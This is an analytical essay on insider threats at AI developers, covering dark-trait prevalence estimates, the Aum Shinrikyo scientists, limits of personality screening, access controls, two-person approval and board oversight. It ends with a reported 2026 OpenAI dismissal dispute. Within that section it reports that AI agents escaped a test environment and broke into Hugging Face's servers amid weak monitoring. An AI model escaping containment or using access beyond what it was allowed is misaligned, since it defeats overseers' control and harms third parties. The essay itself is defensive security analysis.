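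An annual rate between 1 per 10,000 and 1 per 2,000 employees seems reasonable for serious acts of all kinds. For a company of 5,300, that is 0.6 to 2.9 acts a year. The headcount excludes contractors, whom Delaney and colleagues include among the people whose privileged access could make them a threat.

### Wanting to profit and wanting to destroy

Most people with dark traits are self-interested. A Machiavellian who steals model weights wants to sell them, and he needs a functioning economy to spend the money in. A narcissist wants admirers. Neither has any reason to want a catastrophe, which would probably harm him too. Someone willing to steal from an AI developer is therefore usually unwilling to help destroy a city.

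A self-interested insider could still contribute to a disaster. Someone who sells a model to a criminal group may not care what the group does with it, and an executive who wants to win a race may accept a risk to everyone else. In the large online survey of the Dark Factor, almost 12 per cent of respondents disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Such indifference is enough for most of the harms an insider could do for gain.

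Destructive intent means wanting harm for its own sake. Sadism and spitefulness are the dark traits closest to it, but they are usually directed at particular people. For example, being willing to take a punch so that an enemy gets two doesn't make someone inclined to attack strangers.

The insider most likely to cause a catastrophe on purpose would have to be cold, patient and skilled as well as destructive. A calculation with mostly invented fractions gives an idea of how rare this combination might be:

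- Start with the 106 people who score high on psychopathy in a company of 5,300.
- Suppose that half of them are patient rather than impulsive, which leaves 53.
- Suppose that one in five of those has the skill and access to cause a catastrophe, which leaves about 11.
- Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of those would want to, which leaves 0.01.

On these numbers, about one company in a hundred would employ such a person. Even if every high scorer were patient and skilled, this estimate would rise only tenfold. Nobody has measured the last fraction, and it could be wrong by far more in either direction. If it were 1 in 100, one company in ten would have such an employee.

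The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a person with ordinary scores becomes destructive through ideology, or that several people have the necessary qualities between them.

### Trained scientists in Aum Shinrikyo

Both things seem to have happened in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that the attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500.

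The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, had attracted several well-educated followers. Seiichi Endo, who led the work on biological weapons, had studied genetic engineering and medicine as a graduate student at Kyoto University. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the production of sarin, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. One of the men who released the gas was a heart surgeon. They had joined a religious movement, and Asahara gave them their murderous tasks only later.

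Members of Aum Shinrikyo murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son in 1989, before the sect failed to gain influence through elections. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* says that the sect looked for more violent methods after that failure, which can't be the whole explanation given the earlier murders. In 1990 the sect set up its first weapons laboratory and sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and American military bases. The toxin was so crudely made that nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the sect released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Residents complained of the smell and some pets and birds died, but no people were hurt.

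Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study of why the sect succeeded with chemical weapons but failed with biological ones (CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011)). His team interviewed important members, including some on death row (NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). At the study's launch, Danzig said that making biological weapons requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)).

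Scientific training did not stop Asahara's scientifically trained followers from taking part in mass murder, but that does not show they were psychopaths. Nobody seems to have measured their traits, and obedience and religious belief could explain their behaviour at least as well. They applied their skills to a purpose that Asahara supplied, so a company could employ dangerous people even if no single employee combines all four qualities.

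The Aum Shinrikyo case is also some evidence that malicious capable insiders are rare. A charismatic leader needed years of indoctrination to turn a small number of scientists into killers, and hardly any other group has done the same, although millions of people have scientific training. But the failure of Aum's biological programme shouldn't reassure AI developers much, because Endo lacked practical experience with the organisms he was trying to use, while a senior AI researcher has worked with the company's own systems every day.

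The sect also sought information outside its own laboratories. US Senate investigators reported that a member who worked for Mitsubishi Heavy Industries helped others enter one of the company's research centres and copy files. For an AI developer, an employee who belongs to such a group may be a more realistic danger than a lone genius who wants to end the world.

### Are such people common enough to matter?

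Since Althaus and Baumann's essay, others who share their concern have argued that malevolent people are common enough to influence how advanced AI turns out. They give two reasons. First, even if the people controlling such AI were only as malevolent as the general population, there would be a real chance that one of them would misuse it. Second, malevolent people probably want power more than others and are somewhat better at getting it, so the people in control are likely to be more malevolent than average.

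The formula for groups supports the first reason. Suppose that ten people make the most important decisions at the leading developers. If the rate of high psychopathy scores is 2 per cent, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of the ten scores high. At 3.5 per cent, which allows for high scorers being promoted more often, the chance is 30 per cent. Both chances are much too large to ignore if a single leader could do lasting damage.

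The argument is weak where it moves from a high score on dark triad traits to a disaster. A leader with little empathy may run a company competently for decades, especially if the board and the law make that the best way to stay rich and admired. *Risks from malevolent actors*, by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, says it is unclear how large the problem is compared with others and that very little work exists on it. 80,000 Hours still thinks the problem is worth some people's careers, and cites Hitler and Stalin as precedents.

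There are several reasons to expect fewer high scorers at an AI developer than in other companies:

- **Hiring filters.** Candidates often go through many interviews, and some have published papers with people who already work at the company. Interviewers are easily charmed, but former colleagues have had longer to notice how someone behaves.
- **Reputation.** AI research at the highest level is a fairly small field, and a person who steals ideas or bullies juniors may become known for it.
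- **Mission.** Some applicants want to prevent AI from harming people, which is not a common ambition among the callous.

Fast growth weakens the first two. Anthropic grew by about 4,400 employees between the end of 2024 and September 2026, or about ten every working day. At least four in five of its staff had therefore been there less than two years. A company growing this fast has to hire many people none of its employees know.

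Caring about the mission doesn't guarantee that an employee is trustworthy either. In 2012 the psychologist Jochen Gebauer and his colleagues described "communal" narcissists, who see themselves as exceptionally caring and want to be admired for it. Such a person might be drawn to a company that says it is protecting humanity, and might sincerely believe that nobody else can be trusted to do it. They would be hard to distinguish from other idealists in an interview, and might see colleagues' objections as an obstacle to the mission.

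The money, prestige and power that AI developers offer are reasons to expect more high scorers on dark triad traits among their staff. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Pay that high will attract people who care a lot about money, but it also gives employees more to lose if they are caught. People who want power are probably drawn more by the influence that comes with the job, which a company can't remove by changing what it pays.

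None of these considerations has been reliably quantified. Some suggest a higher rate and others a lower one, and neither side seems clearly stronger, so 2 per cent remains a sensible guess for staff as a whole.

Foreign governments could increase the number of harmful acts by insiders even if employees' personalities stay the same. *AI Security Priorities* warns that these governments recruit insiders, and that some applicants for remote IT jobs use stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get inside companies. It estimates that a set of model weights may be worth billions of dollars. Few other employers the size of an AI developer have anything so valuable that an employee could copy.

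Espionage cases suggest, however, that most spies volunteer. Of the 67 recent offenders Herbig studied, 60 per cent volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. Heuer, an American security researcher, found a similar pattern in earlier cases and explains that foreign buyers struggle to find a willing seller without exposing themselves.

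An AI developer's staff may be easier for foreign recruiters to find, because many of them publish papers and list their employer online. Suppose that foreign recruitment added 1 serious act per 2,000 people a year, whatever their traits. That is probably too pessimistic, since recruitment would then account for almost half of all cases. The company of 5,300 would have about 5.5 serious acts a year instead of 2.9, and high scorers' share of them would fall from 9 to 6 per cent. The company might also be slow to notice recruitment because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, AI developers lack governments' classified intelligence about threats.

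## Can an AI developer screen for these traits, and what else protects it?

A personality test would do little to protect an AI developer. Even a good one would wrongly flag about six employees for every one it correctly identified as high in dark triad traits, and hardly anyone it flagged would do serious harm. Limits on what one person can do alone are more promising, because they work regardless of that person's character. But most of these limits restrain engineers far more than chief executives, who can often change the rules.

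### What a test would find

Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, 40 of whom score high on psychopathy. It gives everyone a test that correctly flags 80 per cent of the high scorers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else.

| | High scorers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 196 | 228 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 1,764 | 1,772 |

Only 14 per cent of the 228 flagged people are high scorers. A stricter cutoff would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more of the 40 high scorers.

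Most of the 32 would never do anything seriously wrong. Under the assumptions above, ordinary employees commit 1 serious act a year per 2,000 people, and high scorers are five times as likely to commit one. At those rates, the 32 would commit about 0.8 of the roughly 10.8 serious acts expected across the company in ten years. If the company replaced all 228 flagged people with others who had passed the test, the total would fall to about 10.2. It would have turned away 196 people by mistake to prevent about 6 per cent of the serious acts.

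The US National Research Council described the same problem with lie detectors in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10 spies among 10,000 employees and assumed a more accurate polygraph than the research supported. Setting the test to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees. A threshold that reduced that number to about 40 would catch only two spies.

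The 80 per cent figure is also optimistic. If test scores and psychopathy both follow a bell curve, a test has to correlate at about .75 with the trait to reach it. A test that correlated at .5 would catch about 19 of the 40 high scorers while wrongly flagging as many people as the more accurate test, and only about 9 per cent of the people it flagged would be high scorers.

The case for testing is stronger when a board is filling a single, very powerful job. If 3.5 per cent of candidates for senior posts score high, about 22 per cent of those the better test flagged would be true cases. If the test flags one of five good candidates, the board loses little by looking into that person further, or even by choosing someone else. This is unfair to a candidate the test flagged by mistake, but nobody is entitled to be a chief executive.

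### Faking

All these figures depend on people answering honestly, and job applicants have a reason not to. In 2006, Scott Birkeland and colleagues pooled studies that compared applicants with people who had nothing at stake. The applicants scored almost half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability, but only slightly higher on agreeableness.

Dark-trait scales are open to the same manipulation. In 2001 John Edens and colleagues asked college students to complete a leading psychopathy questionnaire honestly and then again while trying to make a good impression, and the students lowered their scores. On a narcissism scale, however, an applicant trying to make a good impression might raise their score by agreeing with statements like "People see me as a natural leader."

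Faking weakens the test when people fake by different amounts. If everyone lowered their score by the same amount, the company could lower the cutoff to match. If only the high scorers fake, and they lower their scores by half a standard deviation, the good test in the example catches about 54 per cent of them instead of 80 per cent. If they lower their scores by a full standard deviation, it catches about 26 per cent.

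That may be too pessimistic, since psychopathic people aren't necessarily good liars. Norman Poythress and colleagues found in 2001 that prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were no better than others at faking mental illness undetected. But faking good character is a different task, and applicants to an AI developer are presumably better at tests than prisoners are.

Many employers already use integrity tests, which ask about honesty and attitudes to theft. Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled the research in 2012 and found a corrected correlation of .32 between test scores and misconduct at work. The correlation was .42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only about .15 when the evidence came from other people or company records. The lower figure is more relevant to an employer trying to catch people who lie.

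### Harder tests to fool

The simplest way psychologists have tried to reduce faking is to make people choose between statements that sound equally good, or equally bad, so that no answer is obviously virtuous. Mengyang Cao and Fritz Drasgow found in a 2019 meta-analysis that applicants inflate their scores very little on such tests. But most of the tests measured ordinary traits, and it is hard to write a pleasant-sounding statement about callousness.

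Another approach hides the purpose of the test. Lawrence James designed problems that look like tests of logic but have two defensible answers, one of which appeals to people who tend to justify aggression. The test therefore targets something close to the justifying beliefs in the definition of the Dark Factor. But a 2010 meta-analysis by Christopher Berry and colleagues found a correlation of only .16 between scores and misconduct, far below the early estimates. The disguise would also fail with applicants who had read about the test online.

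Althaus and Baumann want research into measures of malevolence that people can't manipulate. Brain scans are the obvious candidate. Researchers have reported average differences between the brains of psychopathic and other offenders, but the findings conflict, and a difference between group averages isn't enough to reliably assess one person. Better measures may emerge, but employers don't have them today.

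Ratings by colleagues are probably the best existing alternative. They predict job performance better than self-ratings do, and in the companies Babiak studied, people high in psychopathy had terrible reputations as team players. Averaging ratings from several colleagues also makes them much more reliable. If any two colleagues' ratings correlate at .30, one rating has a reliability of .30, but the average of five has a reliability of .68 (by the standard formula, 5 × .30 ÷ (1 + 4 × .30)).

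Averaging ratings removes only the errors that raters don't share, so it doesn't help when they all believe the same false rumour or have all been charmed by the same manipulator. Candidates also choose their own referees. An employer would learn more by asking people who used to report to a candidate, since a manipulator has less reason to be nice to subordinates.

### Legal limits and privacy

The closer a test comes to diagnosing a disorder, the harder it is for an American employer to use. The Americans with Disabilities Act bans medical examinations before a job offer. Rent-A-Center used the MMPI, a long clinical personality questionnaire, when considering people for promotion, and in 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that the test was a medical examination because it could reveal mental illness. Tests of ordinary traits such as honesty don't usually count as medical, but Hare's checklist,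 the most trusted measure of psychopathy, probably would.

Sex discrimination law also complicates screening. Men score higher on most dark traits, so a single cutoff would reject a larger share of men than women. The employer might then have to show that the test is relevant to the job, and federal law forbids different cutoffs for men and women. A separate 1988 law bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants.

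Some companies would prefer to monitor employees after hiring them. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 sources on such monitoring. Employers can now combine email monitoring, cameras, records of system use and software that learns each employee's normal behaviour and reports departures from it.

The review links dark traits to an "insider threat of opportunity", a calm and intelligent person who waits for a chance to act and may persuade a colleague to act instead. This description resembles the cold, disciplined insider whom a criminal-record check would miss. However, people with dark traits are on average no more intelligent than anyone else, so that part of the description comes more from the stereotype.

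Gelman and colleagues support focused monitoring but think employers often collect too much. European regulators have punished several employers for doing so. The French regulator fined Amazon's warehouse business €32 million for tracking how quickly workers used their scanners. H&M paid a €35.3 million fine for keeping notes on German employees' health and family problems, which it had accidentally exposed on a network drive. Since February 2025, EU law has also banned AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

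American rules vary by state. Illinois and New York limit when employers can demand access to employees' personal accounts, and Maine's 2026 law requires employers to tell job applicants during interviews about any monitoring. None of these laws stops a company from recording who opens its model weight files.

Too much monitoring also weakens security. If software at the 2,000-person company flags 1 per cent of employees each day, it produces 20 alerts a day, or about 5,000 in a working year, for roughly one serious act. The security team would soon stop reading them carefully. Monitoring only the few systems that hold the weights would produce far fewer alerts, and each would be more likely to matter.

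### Mistaking dissenters for threats

A screening programme would also tend to flag the employees most likely to object to wrongdoing. Low agreeableness is common to all the dark triad traits, but it may also be linked to reporting misconduct. Brita Bjørkelo and colleagues found in a 2010 Norwegian study that less agreeable and more dominant employees were more likely to blow the whistle. A company that removed its disagreeable staff could be left with employees who get on well but don't report misconduct.

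Labels such as "narcissist" are easy to abuse even without a test. A person who insists that the whole company is wrong about a safety risk looks self-important, even if the risk later turns out to be real. In an extreme precedent, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and confined them to hospitals. An American company can't confine people, but it can dismiss them and damage their reputations.

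Even in an honest programme, an employee who learned that he had failed a psychopathy test would reasonably feel insulted, and there is a six in seven chance that the result would be wrong. Grievance is a common motive for insider attacks, so the test might create a few insider threats.

### Experience with nuclear weapons and dangerous germs

Some high-stakes workplaces have tried to judge character for decades. The US armed forces have run a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Before granting access, they review a person's medical, personnel and security records, and a commander decides whether the person is suitable. Afterwards, supervisors and colleagues must report drinking, debt, emotional trouble or anything else that might make someone unreliable. Commanders can suspend people or remove them permanently, and in the 1970s and 1980s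 they removed a few per cent of the workforce each year.

It is hard to say how well the screening works. Nobody is known to have used an American nuclear weapon without authority, but the armed forces also use coded locks and never leave one person alone with a weapon. No comparison group has had the locks without the screening. The programme doesn't guarantee honesty. In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of officers in charge of nuclear missiles had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating.

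After the anthrax letters, the US government considered a similar national programme for scientists who work with the most dangerous germs and toxins. Its biosecurity advisory board recommended against one in 2009, because the evidence that screening would stop an insider was too weak to justify the burden on research. The board preferred to strengthen the culture of responsibility in laboratories. In 2012 the government nevertheless required laboratories to assess the suitability of people working with the highest-risk germs and toxins, and to keep monitoring them.

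Martin and Mercer likewise say that many customary practices in personnel security as a whole have only limited evidence behind them, and they consider the field less mature than cyber security.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan drew lessons from insider cases in nuclear and other high-security organisations. They warn against relying on background checks, relying on any single measure, and assuming that managers will act on obvious warning signs. Ivins's career, if he was guilty, illustrates all three mistakes.

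The temporary suspensions seem the most useful part for an AI developer to copy. A researcher going through a divorce or a bitter dispute could lose access to model weights for a month but keep the same job and pay. Colleagues are more likely to report a worry if doing so won't end somebody's career, and a mistaken suspension does far less harm than a mistaken dismissal.

### Limits that don't depend on character

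Background checks are the usual first step. They find criminal records, invented qualifications and sometimes serious debts, so they are best at excluding impulsive people, few of whom apply to an AI developer. A patient manipulator with a real doctorate will pass. Most known insiders turned against their employers after they were hired, so a check at hiring is also little help in predicting what someone will do years later. The US government now checks many cleared employees' records continuously for this reason, but a private company can't see most of those records.

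Limiting access protects a developer more than screening does. The company has to cut the number of people who can reach the model weights and then keep that number low. Martin and Mercer observe that insiders typically acquire more access than their job gave them. People change teams and keep their old permissions. Making access expire unless someone renews it is an effective remedy.

Two-person approval prevents anyone from copying weights or changing a training run without another person's agreement. If 2 per cent of staff score high on psychopathy, and a system picks the second person at random, the chance that both score high is 1 in 2,500. Real protection will be weaker, because people approve a friend's request without reading it and a saboteur can make a harmful change look routine. But an honest colleague who pays attention is enough to stop the cruder schemes, and the control doesn't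 require anyone to judge a colleague's personality.

Records of who did what help investigators after an incident, and they deter people who expect to be caught. They are reliable only if the person under suspicion can't edit them. Google did not notice Ding's uploads for about 19 months, which suggests that keeping records is easier than getting someone to look at them.

Managers can also reduce employees' reasons for doing harm. The critical-path account implies that a company should take grievances seriously, offer help with money or mental health, and handle refused promotions and dismissals decently. Departures need particular care. Gelman and colleagues cite DTEX's finding that 15 per cent of departing employees stole sensitive intellectual property. DTEX sells monitoring software, and the figure presumably includes many people who kept copies of their own work. Still, removing access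 promptly when people leave takes little effort, and almost nobody objects to it.

### Which of these bind a chief executive?

| Measure | Effect on an engineer | Effect on a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Exclude some people with a record of dishonesty | A board can require them, but a founder was there before the board |
| Limited access | Puts the most valuable files out of reach | Weak if the executive can order someone to grant access |
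| Two-person approval | Forces the engineer to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague | Weak if the executive can choose or dismiss the second person |
| Records of activity | Make misconduct easier to prove | Useful only if someone outside the executive's control reads them |
| Independent board | Little direct effect | Can dismiss the executive, if it learns what is happening and has enough support |
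| Protected reporting | Lets colleagues report misconduct safely | Useful if reports can bypass the executive |

A company could close some of these gaps fairly easily. The head of security could report to a board committee as well as to the chief executive, and only the committee could dismiss whoever holds the post. A rule about model weights could apply to everyone, with no exception for emergencies that executives declare themselves. Outside auditors could periodically check that nobody had bypassed it.

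Executives have an ordinary reason to resist these changes, since each would slow them down. Formal powers are also less useful when a board's members are the chief executive's friends. Even so, such a committee would make it harder for a leader to misuse a model, with only some inconvenience to an honest one.

Protected reporting may be the most important of these, because a chief executive needs other people's help and any of them could speak up. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to give staff who deal with catastrophic risk an anonymous channel for reporting dangers. The company must send monthly updates to each person who files a report, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

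### What developers and governments say they do

RAND's 2024 report on model weights is the common reference point. It defines five security levels by the attackers each could probably stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable governments at level 5. Level 3 could probably stop insiders and criminal hacking groups, but an insider working for a capable government would be much harder to stop. Google DeepMind uses these levels in its safety framework.

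Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced more than 100 security controls for its newest models, including two-person authorisation for access to model weights. That month it also narrowed its security standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can get, lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. These are the employees who could do the most damage alone. Anthropic was open about this gap, and it replaced the whole policy in February 2026.

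OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", as Delaney and colleagues note. An outsider can't tell from this goal how many people can copy a model.

The law doesn't require much more detail. Delaney and colleagues point out that the California and New York laws make developers describe their safety practices and follow them, but set no minimum standard for those practices. The EU's Code of Practice goes further and requires companies that sign it to "protect against insider threats". Delaney and colleagues say their own proposals for reporting on insiders go beyond current industry practice. A count of the people with each level of access, for example, would be far more informative than a promise to take insiders seriously.

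The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed agencies to work with leading developers on protection against insiders and other threats, but it created no duty for the companies. After the recording device turned up at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information, as DiMolfetta and Croxton reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026).

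Some OpenAI employees had complained internally about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Several former employees said the device did not surprise them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how security rules can conflict with open disagreement. In July, the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

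OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that there had been a pattern of violations, but did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that disappearing messages were turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at the safety organisation Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026).

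The researchers reject this account. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say they acted within the company's norms as they then stood, and deny leaking a story about its models to the press. They give a separate explanation for each person:

- Korbak dealt with METR while OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation. He told *Fortune*'s readers through a public post that the company gave him its reason verbally, and that "talking to METR was my job".
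- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. The letter says that he did so in discussion with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, and it failed to. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and says she reported this within minutes.

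Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it wants to protect, and the researchers have an obvious interest in how people see them. The researchers may also have broken a rule that was unclear. A security team has to worry about disappearing messages exchanged with outsiders because a spy would use them, but many people use them simply because they value their privacy.

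If Wang's account is accurate, the problem was access control more than character. If her access had expired automatically, there would have been no email to open and nothing for the company to interpret.

The dismissals could make OpenAI less safe even if they were justified. The researchers say former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Frightened employees report fewer worries about one another, which weakens the defence against ordinary insiders, and they are less likely to challenge their leaders. In a letter that Constantin describes, 20 Democratic members of Congress said that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face break-in. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. The members asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to answer their questions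 by 13 November. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply.

A company can't let every employee decide alone what to tell outsiders, since someone selling secrets could claim to be raising a concern. It can write down in advance which outside experts staff may talk to, about what, and on which systems. Korbak and colleagues ask for such rules in their letter. A company could also let a committee that doesn't answer to the chief executive review any dismissal of safety staff and give the person written reasons.

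California's new law protects staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to act. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so it would not settle a case like Korbak's.
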